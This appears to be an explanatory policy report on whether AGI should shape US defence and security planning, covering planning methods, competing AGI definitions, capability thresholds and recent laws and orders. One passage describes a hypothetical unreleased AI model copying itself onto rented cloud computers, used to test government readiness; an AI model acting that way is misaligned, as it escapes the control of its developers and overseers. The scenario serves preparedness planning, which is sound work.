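# Should AI milestones such as artificial general intelligence shape near-term security planning?

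## How security agencies plan for technologies that may not arrive

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches or exceeds human experts across most cognitive work, though definitions vary. Governments have to decide in time for each budget whether their defence, intelligence and emergency plans should allow for AGI, and leaving it out is also a decision. At the end of 2026, the United States is preparing its defence budget for fiscal year 2028, along with a spending plan that runs to 2032. Some AI developers expect AGI before that plan ends, while other experts expect it decades later. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) describes the experts as disagreeing by orders of magnitude. Defence ministries cannot wait for experts to agree, because equipment ordered now will still be in service in the 2030s.

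Security agencies have faced this kind of uncertainty before. American analysts had to estimate when the Soviet Union would build its first atomic bomb, and officials are now replacing the government's encryption to protect against a kind of quantum computer that, as far as anyone knows, nobody has built.

### Five kinds of planning

Planning methods differ in how much knowledge of the future they require. Threat assessment requires the most, since intelligence analysts have to judge who could do what harm, how soon, and how likely it is. They usually look only a short way ahead. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026) covers threats "primarily during the next year". Britain's National Security Risk Assessment leaves out emerging risks more than two years away, according to Mengesha and colleagues.

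Longer-range estimates can be badly wrong. In October 1946 American analysts judged that the Soviet Union could probably produce an atomic bomb between 1950 and 1953. By July 1948 they considered mid-1953 the most probable date, and they repeated that estimate on 24 August 1949, five days before the first Soviet test. Steury (2005), in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, observes that further analysis had made the estimate more precise but less accurate. The analysts trusted prewar geological surveys, which showed that the Soviets had little usable uranium. They gave too little weight to reports that a chemical works at Bitterfeld, in eastern Germany, was sending the Soviets 30 tons of very pure calcium a month. Total American production was then 3 to 5 tons a year, and only a nuclear programme could have used so much calcium of that purity.

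Multi-year budgets turn judgements of this kind into plans for funding and staff. The United States uses the Future Years Defense Program, which the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) describes as a projection of funding, manpower and forces over five years, with force structure estimates for three more. The Pentagon produces a new one every year, so planners have several chances to correct a bad guess about 2031. They still respond slowly, because work on each year's budget typically begins more than two years before the money is spent. The Congressional Research Service's *DOD Planning, Programming, Budgeting, and Execution (PPBE)* notes that some critics call the approach "industrial-era", particularly in its assumptions about how programmes develop.

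Every budget relies on a forecast, even if nobody states it. In 1919 the British government stated its forecast when it told the armed services to prepare their estimates on the assumption that there would be no great war for ten years. The Prime Minister was still explaining this instruction to the House of Commons five years later (Hansard 1924). The 1919 forecast was correct. But in 1928 Winston Churchill, then Chancellor of the Exchequer, persuaded the Cabinet to make the rule renew itself, so the ten years never ran out and the assumption stood until someone overturned it. The Cabinet did so in March 1932, and two years later it was planning to make up the accumulated shortages within five years. Since the 1980s historians have blamed the rule for less of the interwar squeeze on British forces than earlier historians did, but it remains a clear example of officials no longer having to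 defend a date they planned around.

Contingency planning lets officials or commanders prepare for an event that may never happen, without first agreeing when it would happen or how likely it is. The Army War College's *Contingency Plans* sets out the levels of detail at which American commanders write such plans outside a crisis. The simplest may be a memorandum with several possible courses of action, while the next level up describes the operation and the major forces for it. Planners still have to anticipate correctly what the event will be like. Pandemic influenza topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, yet the preparations failed against COVID-19. Mengesha and colleagues say this happened because planners did not anticipate that people without symptoms would spread the disease, though that can hardly have been the only cause.

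In scenario planning, officials test what they have against a set of imagined futures instead of a single event. This doesn't require probabilities, but the scenarios must be varied, and the people who choose them can easily pick too narrow a range. In the mid-2000s American officials used 15 National Planning Scenarios to work out what the country should be able to do in a domestic emergency. Twelve of the 15 concerned terrorism, which tilted the resulting list of capabilities towards terrorist attacks. Nobody updated the scenarios, and they kept shaping the list long after the threats had changed.

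In capability-based planning, planners ask what a government should be able to do, regardless of who or what creates the need or when it arises. Davis, in *Analytic Architecture for Capabilities-Based Planning, Mission-System Analysis, and Transformation*, defined it as planning under uncertainty for a wide range of challenges, within an economic framework that forces choices. The committee behind the National Academies' *Naval Analytical Capabilities* (2005) adopted that definition because there was no official one. It added that planners should keep studying particular threats, since the main weakness of the older, threat-based method was its reliance on single scenarios.

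Davis gives an example from his own career, a 1979 Pentagon study of possible wars in the Persian Gulf. The study led to a fleet of ships that waited at sea with equipment for marine brigades. It measured success by the forces that could reach the Gulf within days, about ten days, and a month to six weeks. Its illustrative scenario was an Iraqi invasion of Kuwait, which changed to a defence of Iran after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan. The ships suited both scenarios because planners had insisted from the start that the brigades be able to go anywhere in the world.

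Mengesha and colleagues want governments to treat AI in this way. They call the usual approach today "predict-then-act", in which officials rank risks by likelihood and impact and prepare for the highest-ranked ones. The alternative still takes judgement, because someone has to choose which effects matter and no ministry can afford every capability that a long list of scenarios would suggest.

The American response to quantum computing combines several of these methods and is perhaps the nearest parallel to planning for AGI. A powerful enough quantum computer could break much of the encryption that protects government data, banking and private messages. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence judges that no country has yet built one and that the timeframe is unclear. Vought (2026), the director of the White House budget office, nonetheless ordered federal agencies in *Execution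 of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography* to remove as much of the risk as is feasible by the end of 2030 and to finish migrating the remaining systems in 2035. The order does not cover national security systems. Part of the reason for haste is that foreign actors may already be collecting encrypted data to read once the machines exist, as the House Republican Policy Committee (2026) says in its summary of the policy. Data that must stay secret until 2035 is therefore already at risk, even if the computer is years away.

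Unlike anyone planning for AGI, these planners know which ability they fear and which cryptographic algorithms it would defeat. They also have replacements to install, which government scientists and outside cryptographers spent ten years choosing. The main thing they don't know is when the ability might arrive.

### Who does the work

Defence ministries control most of the money. At the Pentagon, each military service and agency draws up five-year projections, the Director of Cost Assessment and Program Evaluation reviews them, and the comptroller prepares the yearly budget request to Congress. Congress has told the Pentagon to set up a committee on AGI.

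Intelligence agencies supply the threat assessments. In the United States, the National Intelligence Council prepares the annual assessment with the other agencies. Some intelligence bodies have duties specific to AI, including the Artificial Intelligence Security Center at the National Security Agency. The Senate Intelligence Committee (2026) proposed additional functions for the center in a bill in May. National security councils coordinate departments for a president or prime minister, and they can order work that no single department would start. The 1979 Gulf study began because the American council, under Zbigniew Brzezinski, concluded that the country's strategic planning had a gap.

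AI security institutes, which some countries call AI safety institutes, are the newest of these agencies. Their staff test advanced models for dangerous abilities before release. A defence planner might ask them whether a model can find and exploit software flaws unaided, which is a narrower question than whether it amounts to AGI and easier to test.

Research bodies also advise governments, though they have no command authority. RAND, the American institute where Davis worked, began an initiative on AGI in December 2023. Its *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* has since run hundreds of simulations to prepare officials, company leaders, academics and foreign partners for disruption caused by advanced AI. Operating income and philanthropic gifts fund this work. In *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, which launched the initiative's newsletter, Mitre and Predd conceded that the threshold to AGI may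 be unknowable and that timelines are uncertain. But they argued that assuming AGI will not arrive would expose the United States to the unacceptable risk of having no ideas ready if it did.

### Why AI fits these methods badly

A defence ministry normally writes the specification for its major weapons, pays for their development and watches the tests, so it knows roughly what it will have and when. Private companies build the most advanced AI, largely for commercial customers, and they decide what to train, when to test it and what to tell the government. Intelligence agencies are used to looking for secret programmes in foreign states, but they have much less practice assessing a domestic company whose staff may not know what a model can do until they have trained it.

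Officials have a few ways of finding out. Institutes can test a model before release, but that does little for a model that a company keeps for its own use. Several leading developers have adopted "if-then commitments", voluntary promises to take stated precautions if a model gains a stated dangerous ability. The thresholds differ between companies, and Mengesha and colleagues find that there is no reliable way to confirm whether a model has crossed one. The European Union and California now require reports of serious incidents, and New York's law applies from January 2027. These reports reach the government after something has gone wrong, and they help only if the office that receives them can work out the cause and contain the damage.

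Mengesha and colleagues consider an unreleased model that copies itself onto rented cloud computers. They use the case to show how much a government can settle without any forecast: who would detect the copy, which agency would be responsible, and what legal powers would let the government shut the computers down. In a small pilot, they rated 13 government capabilities against a range of AI crises and judged that a competent government could seldom improvise them in time. Capabilities that depended on private AI infrastructure tended to be the least available. The ratings are the team's own and cover a fifth of the capabilities on its list, so they are more useful as an illustration of the difficulty than as a measurement.

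AI also fits poorly into threat assessments organized around enemies. The American assessment gave AI far more space in 2026 than in the two previous years. But Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) noted that the agencies treated it less as a separate threat than as something that shapes the threats from China, Russia, terrorist groups and others. An AGI that initially belonged to one company would be even harder to classify by country.

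### The case for planning around AGI

People who want AGI to shape near-term security plans argue in many different ways, but most versions of the case rest on five premises.

1. Planners can define the milestone well enough to recognise it. Some researchers have proposed levels and tests, while others doubt that AGI will be a single event that anyone could observe.

2. AGI may well come within the planning window of about five years. Forecasters disagree about the date, and planners disagree about how small a chance still deserves a plan.

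3. Its arrival would change security greatly. Some expect a fast and lasting gain in power for the first state to have it, and others expect armies and economies to absorb it slowly, as they did electricity.

4. Preparing early helps. Supporters point to measures with a long lead time, meaning a long gap between the decision and the finished measure, while sceptics reply that plans made before anyone has seen the technology will fit it badly.

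5. The preparation does not cost or endanger more than it saves. Critics fear that it would draw money away from better-understood threats, or that a state arming for a race to AGI would start one.

If all five premises hold, near-term plans should take AGI into account. How much a government relies on each premise depends on the decision it is making. An official can write a contingency plan without deciding when AGI will arrive, provided that the description of the event is usable. A ministry that moves money from shipbuilding to defences against AGI in this five-year plan needs all five premises to hold, and needs fairly strong support for the one about timing. Better protection for government computer networks would be worth having even if AGI never came, so a minister can approve it without taking a view on AGI.

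## What would count as an AGI milestone

The first premise of the case for planning is that officials could recognise AGI if it arrived. An AI milestone is a level of capability that people treat as an event when an AI system reaches it, so a plan can begin there, as a war plan begins with an invasion. Such a plan only works if officials looking at the same system agree on whether it has reached that level.

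Planners might well disagree at present about what counts as AGI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), lists eight definitions. Most concern what AI can do, but one concerns its effects on the economy and society. According to the report, players' policy advice in exercises in 2024 varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much warning they expected.

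### Definitions from companies and researchers

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work". This definition is attractive because economists already measure work and its value, but Sarma and colleagues point out that it doesn't specify which tasks qualify or what "most" means. A system that could do most of an economy's tasks might still be unable to do the ones that earn most of the wages. In their own report, they use a slightly lower bar, AI that does most such work at or above human level, whether or not it pursues goals by itself.

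High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is a term from surveys of AI researchers. Grace and colleagues, whose survey is the main source of expert dates, define it as machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. An earlier survey by Müller and Bostrom used the term for machines that could "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human", which is a much lower bar. The two definitions are easy to confuse, and the RAND report gives both. Language models wrote most of that report's text, which the researchers then checked.

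Grace and colleagues also ask about the full automation of labour, when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Since occupations consist of tasks, this should happen at about the same time as HLMI, yet the median forecasts for the two were 69 years apart. Sarma and colleagues say that full automation also requires deployment, but the survey told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption. Experts may answer differently when they picture jobs instead of tasks.

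*Levels of AGI* (Morris et al., 2024), a paper from Google DeepMind, replaces the single threshold with a scale. It rates a system's performance and generality separately. A general system is "competent" if it does most non-physical tasks at least as well as the median skilled adult. "Expert" means the 90th percentile of skilled adults, "virtuoso" the 99th, and "superhuman" better than everyone. Autonomy has its own scale, from a tool that a person controls to an agent that works alone, because the people who deploy a system decide how much freedom to give it. A planner could use "competent AGI" as a fairly definite milestone, but someone would still have to choose the tasks and find skilled adults to compare the system against.

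Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as AI with the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Drawing on psychology, they divide this into ten areas, such as reasoning, memory and perception, and adapt tests designed for people. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, with critical gaps in long-term memory. An official could track such a score from year to year but would learn little from it about what a system could do in a war.

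### Definitions in American law

The Pentagon's committee on AGI has no statutory definition of the term. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), which created the committee, names AGI in four of the committee's six duties. One of them covers systems that "approach or achieve artificial general intelligence". The section defines "innovation ecosystem", but that term matters only for deciding who may sit on the committee. The members must decide for themselves what AGI is and how close a system must come to count as approaching it.

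In June 2026 US Representative Harrigan proposed defining AGI as systems that match or exceed human expert performance "across a wide variety of domains" (*Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, 2026). The domains include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear applications, cyber offence, model autonomy, persuasion, research and development, and self-improvement.

The amendment's definition lists capabilities that worry security agencies. It omits accounting, nursing and teaching, so a system might qualify even if people still did much of the work in the economy. It is unclear whether a system must reach expert level in every listed domain or only in several. Two of the items, being an autonomous model and modifying itself, also have no human experts to compare a system with. Harrigan apparently didn't expect one line to be enough, because the amendment would also require the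 Pentagon to write its own definitions for several tiers of AGI, emphasizing the capabilities most important to national security.

### Capability, deployment and social change

Sarma and colleagues separate three events that people often treat as one when they talk about AGI arriving. A capability exists once some system has it, probably inside the company that built the system. Deployment comes when organisations build the capability into widely used products or ways of working. Social change begins when the capability measurably affects productivity, jobs, national security or relations between states.

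The gaps between these events can be long. American factories used electricity for two to four decades before productivity rose across the sector. AI may spread faster because companies can deliver software over the internet almost instantly. ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch. Very capable AI might also help speed up its own deployment. Still, a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

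Most of the definitions above concern capability, but "transformative AI", also on the RAND list, is defined by its effect on society. It means AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Historians might eventually agree on whether that had happened, but planners have to make decisions before then.

Sarma and colleagues advise security agencies to watch for capabilities, because a dangerous system can do harm before many people use it. Labour and education ministries can wait for signs in the economy. But capabilities are the hardest sign for outsiders to see, because they appear first inside a company. The RAND team also doubts that laboratory tests could confirm the broad, real-world abilities that cause the most concern.

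Some proposals avoid this problem by setting the threshold at an amount of computing power used in training, which officials may find easier to observe. But models trained with the same amount of computing power can have quite different abilities, and a developer can stop just short of the threshold.

### Three hard cases

The best AI systems of late 2026 are hard to classify. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026) reports that the company's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, in October. In November, AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. Yet in the best published result on ordinary freelance work, AI matches a human professional about 41% of the time.

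That figure comes from the Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025. They give AI agents freelance projects that clients had paid for, and count how often the result is at least as good as the human professional's. The best agent at the time scored 2.5%. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, and about 21% each for its Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

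These systems clearly fall short of the survey definition of HLMI, which requires every task. The 41% score doesn't show that they are close to doing "most" work, the threshold in OpenAI's charter, because the index covers only freelance projects done on a computer, which are a small part of the economy. The human level on the index would also be below 100%, because a second professional given the same brief would sometimes do worse than the first.

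Google DeepMind's levels handle this unevenness better because a system's general level depends on its performance across most tasks. The systems may be at or near superhuman level in parts of mathematics, but that cannot raise their general level much. Under Harrigan's wording, an official could argue either way on whether the systems qualify, depending on how many of the listed domains a system must master. The answer may also change quickly, since the top score on the index rose about sixteenfold in a little over a year, less time than the Pentagon takes to prepare a budget.

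Suppose a developer builds a system better than any human at breaking into computer networks, but poor at nearly everything else. It would not be AGI under any of these definitions. Google DeepMind would class it as superhuman but narrow, and it would not meet Harrigan's requirement of a wide variety of domains. A hostile state could still use it to shut down ports and power stations. A ministry that had tied its network defences to the arrival of AGI would have no reason to act.

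A model that a company keeps for its own use could be AGI under OpenAI's charter, the HLMI definition or the Harrigan amendment, because all three depend on what a system can do, regardless of who uses it. But the government might not know that the model exists. If the company did announce it, officials would be relying on the judgement of people with a great deal of money at stake.

The table applies each definition to the two cases in which officials can at least see the system.

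| Definition | Best AI of late 2026 | System superb only at cyber attack | Most useful for |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Disputed, because of "most" | Not AGI | Judging how much paid work AI could take over |
| HLMI (Grace and colleagues) | Not reached | Not reached | Comparing experts' forecasts over time |
| Full automation of labour | Not reached | Not reached | Thinking about the long-term future of jobs |
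| Google DeepMind's levels | Very high in parts of mathematics, general level disputed | Superhuman but narrow | Describing progress short of the final level |
| Section 1535 | No definition to apply | No definition to apply | Telling officials to study the subject |
| Harrigan | Disputed, because of the list of domains | Not AGI | Directing attention to military dangers |

### Milestones or capability thresholds

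Some officials and companies have concluded that they should watch for capability thresholds rather than a single milestone. A capability threshold is a specific, testable ability, such as hacking without human help, that triggers a response whether or not AGI exists.

In 2023, Britain's Government Office for Science concluded that "a focus on the concept of AGI may not be productive" in *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)*, a research paper and not a statement of policy. It reasoned that a model's risks come from its capabilities and how people use them. A model that far surpassed humans at some tasks but lagged behind at others might still be dangerous, even if few people would call it AGI.

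The office had consulted more than 50 experts and found that experts' definitions of AGI varied. It expected people to dispute whether any future system had reached AGI, and noted that many of those who said AGI was imminent had a commercial interest in it. AI has improved greatly since then, but this argument doesn't depend on how good the models are.

Sarma and colleagues agree that dangerous capabilities may come before AGI under any definition. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind base their if-then commitments on such capabilities, not on AGI. The American government has also adopted a test that doesn't use AGI. The White House's June 2026 order, *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security*, provides for classified benchmarking of AI models. According to Heise's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else*, the National Security Agency will use a secret benchmark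 to decide which new models count as "frontier". Developers in the voluntary scheme can ask whether a model still in development is likely to qualify. Secrecy should make it harder to train a model to the test, but it also prevents outside experts from judging whether the threshold is sensible.

Capability thresholds have problems of their own. The UK government paper acknowledged that there were no universally agreed measures of dangerous characteristics. A list of thresholds also covers only the dangers its writers thought of, and a general system could be dangerous in a way that nobody had listed.

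Some of the largest effects expected from AGI would also come from its breadth. An employer still needs an analyst when a system does nine tenths of the analyst's job, but a system that does the whole job and the jobs around it could let the employer replace an entire department. A government that monitored only thresholds for weapons and hacking could get no warning of this. AI research is another example, since it involves choosing questions, writing code, running experiments and judging the results. A system that could do all of this might speed up the development of its successors, which could then cross several other thresholds between one government review and the next.

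Supporters of thresholds have a fairly good answer about AI research, because they can make its automation a threshold too. Anthropic's safety policy already does this, and a company can measure how much of its research is done by AI. A single test of whether AI can replace whole workforces is harder to devise, but an agency could track the breadth of AI's abilities as it grows, using something like the Remote Labor Index alongside tests for specific dangers.

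The UK government paper suggests another indicator of breadth. It lists abilities that most definitions of AGI would require, including better memory, planning, accuracy and autonomy, and proposes that officials develop ways to measure them. An agency that measured these abilities would learn something about how close AGI was without having to decide whether it had arrived.

The first premise therefore holds only in a weaker form. Officials can define particular abilities well enough to test for them, and they can track how much ordinary work AI can do. But with the definitions now in use, they probably could not agree on the year AGI arrived.

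### "Super Intelligence" in the American government

American officials now have another problem with vocabulary. On 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", or SI. Researchers already use superintelligence to mean AI far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, a level beyond AGI. A week before the order, Croxton (2026) had explained in *'Super Intelligence'* that the president was rebranding AI with "an existing term of art".

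Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* that the order covers letters, press statements, websites, reports and policy documents, but exempts old rules, contracts and grants. Under the order, "Super Intelligence" means whatever federal law already defines as AI. Giella (2026) quoted that definition in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. It covers any machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have set. An email spam filter would seem to qualify. Systems that meet this definition have existed for decades, so "Super Intelligence" in this sense can't serve as a milestone.

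The legal position may change. The president gave his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to draft a definition for Congress and to consider whether it should replace the one in the statute. Dickey pointed out in *AI by any other name?* that the order left existing legal definitions alone for now, so section 1535 still uses "artificial general intelligence" without defining it.

On 13 November the Pentagon renamed its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office the Super Intelligence Office. Cameron Stanley, who leads it, called this "a clear signal of where the Department of War is going", in a statement carried by Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026). According to Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026), the office still supports the same software, including the Maven Smart System,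 and existing programmes continue. Four other departments, including State and Homeland Security, have given their chief AI officers new titles to match. Terrill (2026) reported in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* that some experts consider the term more aspirational than accurate.

The main problem for planners is ambiguity. The White House website *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* opens with "America is in a race for Super Intelligence." A reader who knows the research term would take this to mean a race to build something smarter than any human, but by the order's definition it is a race in a technology that federal offices use every day. A foreign intelligence analyst might reasonably wonder which was meant. A five-year defence plan that set aside money to prepare for "Super Intelligence" would be equally ambiguous, since the money could go to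 office software or to defences against a machine that nobody has yet built.

Agencies have not applied the new term consistently. Giella found a State Department page that described an agreement as its flagship effort on "Super Intelligence" and then used "AI" four times. California's governor has ordered state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence". Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, predicts that Congress will use "SI" only for a model at or near superintelligence. If Lieu is right, a defence bill and the Pentagon plan written to carry it out could use the same term for very different things.

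## What United States security agencies have done about AGI

A December 2025 law requires the Pentagon to study AGI, and a committee of senior defence officials must report on it by 31 January 2027. Six months after the law passed, public documents did not show whether the committee existed. Most of what American security agencies have done concerns AI already on sale. They have tried to buy it faster and secure it better, and since the autumn of 2026 the White House has pressed the companies that make it to report when something goes wrong.

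### Two presidential memoranda

In October 2024 President Biden issued National Security Memorandum 25, on AI in defence and intelligence. President Trump replaced it on 5 June 2026 and withdrew the accompanying guidance. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the change as a shift in priority from cautious governance to fast adoption. Fudan University's *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026), which appeared in China within three weeks, also emphasises speed, opening with the instruction to the military and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster.

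The White House's new *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) does not mention AGI. Its main purpose is to get the most advanced commercial models to soldiers and intelligence officers quickly. Agencies had until early October to change their buying rules so they could bring in new models from several suppliers. By the same date, they had to start sharing data and models with each other, write a training course and propose common methods for testing AI. The government's personnel office had to begin building a reserve of outside AI experts for agencies to call on. The president's science adviser and budget director had until early September to plan secure data centres for the next generation of AI and a test range for national security uses.

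Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, instead sees the memorandum and the order of 2 June, which set up voluntary testing of new models, as signs of a more cautious stance than the administration took in 2025. The June order supports this reading, but the memorandum supports it less. It requires AI systems to be reliable and controllable, meaning that staff can monitor and correct them, yet much of its caution concerns suppliers. Agencies must make sure that no company can disable an AI system that American forces depend on, or materially alter it without the government's approval. The Pentagon had good reason to consider this, because it had fallen out with Anthropic over contract terms in February, as Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) recall in *The NDAA*, a commentary on the annual defence act.

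An agency could carry out every instruction in the memorandum without considering AGI, but some of the work would still be useful if AGI arrived. The Director of National Intelligence must prioritize intelligence about foreign AI. Several agencies must offer to help American developers secure their models, including against rivals who copy a model by training another one on its answers. Officials must also review their AI policies every year, so the 2026 rules shouldn't stay in force long after a sudden advance.

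### How a bill about AGI became a law about advanced AI

The Pentagon's duty to study AGI began with the Senate bill *S. 2604* (2025), which Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, introduced on 31 July to create an Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee. All five of the committee's duties concerned AGI, which the bill defined as systems with the potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks.

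Members of Congress often add smaller proposals to the annual defence policy act, the National Defense Authorization Act. The act for fiscal year 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025, contains a revised version of Rounds's committee in section 1535. House and Senate negotiators gave it a broader name, the Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee, and left out the definition of AGI. When they published their text, DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* used IBM's definition to explain the committee to readers.

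The table compares Rounds's bill with the version that the U.S. Congress enacted.

| Subject | Rounds's bill | Section 1535 |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | No separate duty | A policy for systems more advanced than any that exist, including any that approach or achieve AGI |
| Technology | The current path of models that would support AGI | The forecast path, over several time horizons, of models that could enable AGI |
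| Adversaries' progress | Their progress towards AGI | Their uses of AI, including any pursuit of AGI |
| Effects on American forces | Military applications and implications of AGI | Effects of putting "advanced or general purpose" AI into Pentagon networks |
| Adoption | A strategy for adopting AGI, with loans and purchase commitments as possible funding | A strategy for adopting and overseeing "advanced or general purpose" AI, with ways for humans to override it |
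| Threats | Adversaries' use of AGI | Adversaries' use of advanced AI, including AGI |
| Meetings | No minimum | At least one every three months |

The broader wording lets members study a narrow but dangerous system, such as one that excels only at hacking, without deciding whether it is AGI. But they could also fill much of their report with the chatbots and agents that the Pentagon already buys, since "general purpose" describes almost any large language model. Basumallik and colleagues summarise the duties on operational effects and adoption as covering AGI, which was true of Rounds's bill, but the law is worded more loosely.

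Two of the changes make the committee's task harder. Its members must write a policy for systems more advanced than any that exist. They must also analyse where the technology is heading over several time horizons, whereas Rounds had asked about its current path. They will therefore need to estimate how soon more capable systems might come, even if they give a wide range of dates.

Congress chose committee members who can reassign money and staff. The deputy defence secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead the committee. The second-ranking officers of the Army, Navy, Marine Corps, Air Force, Space Force and National Guard Bureau sit on it, along with the comptroller, the chief AI officer and the under secretaries for acquisition, research and intelligence. Congress didn't name the under secretary for policy, who helps write the guidance for war plans, or the director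 of Cost Assessment and Program Evaluation, who reviews the five-year spending projections. An AGI plan would need both officials, and the Secretary of Defense can add them.

The members also have to estimate the money, staff and infrastructure that AI will require, and set measurable goals that budget officials can use. The committee's report is due only days before a president normally sends the budget to Congress in early February, so the Pentagon will already have settled nearly all of its request for fiscal year 2028. The report could more easily influence the request for fiscal year 2029, which covers spending from October 2028.

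### Whether the committee has met

The Secretary of Defense had to set up the committee by 1 April 2026. Basumallik and colleagues found no public material through 30 June showing whether it existed or had met. The Pentagon doesn't have to announce either step, so this doesn't prove that it missed the deadline. Even a committee that started on time might meet only three or four times before its report was due.

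The law gives the committee no staff or budget, so the Pentagon has to draw both from its existing resources. Basumallik and colleagues worry that the members, who already have demanding jobs, will delegate the work to people with less authority. Those people could write a report that satisfies Congress but puts off the difficult disagreements. But the Pentagon has used similar committees to speed up its work on software and autonomous systems, and pressure from Congress may also help. In March, Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth for a staff briefing within 60 days on the plans for the committee, and suggested that the committee look at AI competition with China.

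The deputy secretary has to publish the unclassified part of the report, so the public should be able to check whether it contains what the law requires, such as a forecast for the technology, an estimate of resources, and options for defending against an adversary's AI. If it offers only general principles, the senior members probably did not spend much time on it.

The committee will then have 11 months before the law expires on 31 December 2027, with no further report to write. Basumallik and colleagues think this period could matter more than the report, since the members could use it to put their policies into practice across the department. Congress would have to keep asking about progress, because the law sets no more deadlines.

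### Proposals for the 2027 defence act

Some members of Congress want more than a temporary committee. Harrigan proposed a permanent AGI Preparedness Initiative under the Pentagon's chief AI officer. His June 2026 amendment would define AGI by a list of mostly dangerous abilities.

The chief AI officer's staff would define several tiers of AGI and use the definitions to help decide what intelligence to collect and what to buy. They would run wargames, some of them classified, about how AGI could cause a crisis, upset existing war plans or give the United States an opportunity. They would also write response plans for these situations, including how the Pentagon would work with AI developers and the companies that provide large computing clusters. Then they would look for gaps in the department's legal powers, staff and contacts. This contingency planning would suit the case that Mengesha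 and colleagues describe, in which a model copies itself onto rented computers.

A separate group of analysts would watch China and other adversaries. They would write a classified assessment at least once a year and keep a database of Chinese military AI programmes, including their key people, the supplies they depend on and when they might reach particular capabilities. The analysts would also look for ways to reduce the dangers of the competition itself. Other staff would study whether nuclear secrecy rules could help stop the most dangerous systems from spreading, and whether the Pentagon should run its own project to build AGI.

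The Harrigan amendment would also bring AGI into war planning. Within a year of its becoming law, the chief AI officer would have to produce a plan for using the initiative's findings in joint planning, including updates to contingency plans and to the plans that allocate forces around the world. Section 1535 has no such requirement, so its committee can finish its work without any change to war plans.

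The amendment contains detailed instructions but no money. At least half of the technical staff working on AGI would need graduate-level education, or equivalent experience, in AI or a related field. They could also spend at least 90 days at a time at AI companies and research laboratories to keep their knowledge current. Every general and admiral would take a course covering the prospects for AGI. The Pentagon would have to report on how well the chief AI officer had carried out existing duties and where the office had fallen short, which may mean Harrigan had doubts about the office that would take on this work.

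On 27 March, With Honor Action (2026), a group that promotes bipartisan national security bills, asked senators to make the chief AI officer responsible for dealing with threats from AGI. It described the job in much the same words as Harrigan did in June, so the two proposals may have a common source. The group also wanted the Pentagon's annual report on Chinese military power to assess China's progress towards AGI.

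The Senate's version of the 2027 act does not seem to take up either idea. According to the Senate Armed Services Committee's summary, the bill would extend the China report to 2032. The summary does not mention AGI there or among the bill's AI measures, which deal with nearer problems. The Pentagon would deploy AI agents across the department, write security standards for them, and assess whether its personnel lose essential skills when they rely on AI. The committee is willing to plan for immature technology, since it also wants a framework for assessing future quantum computers. A summary can omit small provisions, so the bill itself may contain something on AGI.

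Harrigan offered the amendment to the House Rules Committee, which decides which amendments members may debate. It shows what Harrigan wanted, but the House may have disagreed. According to Basumallik and colleagues, negotiations on the House and Senate versions of the act were speeding up in July. The two versions covered autonomous weapons, AI procurement and adversaries' AI capabilities, among other subjects. Basumallik and colleagues thought the final act might contain even more on AI than the act for 2026, because Congress would probably pass few other bills in an election year.

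### Plans for AI already in use

Hegseth has emphasised speed more than Congress has. On 9 January 2026, three weeks after section 1535 became law, he issued an AI strategy containing the phrase "speed wins". In another passage quoted by Basumallik and colleagues, he wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is how well an AI system's behaviour matches what people intend.

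The Secretary's argument is reasonable for many present systems. An analyst can check an AI's summary of intelligence reports, and an enemy with better software could win a battle. But the argument is a poor guide to AGI, because people would find it much harder to catch the errors of a system that matched or exceeded experts across most cognitive work, and a badly aligned one could do far more damage before anyone noticed. Congress asked the steering committee for a "risk-informed" strategy, so the committee may have to limit the scope of the Secretary's argument or contradict it.

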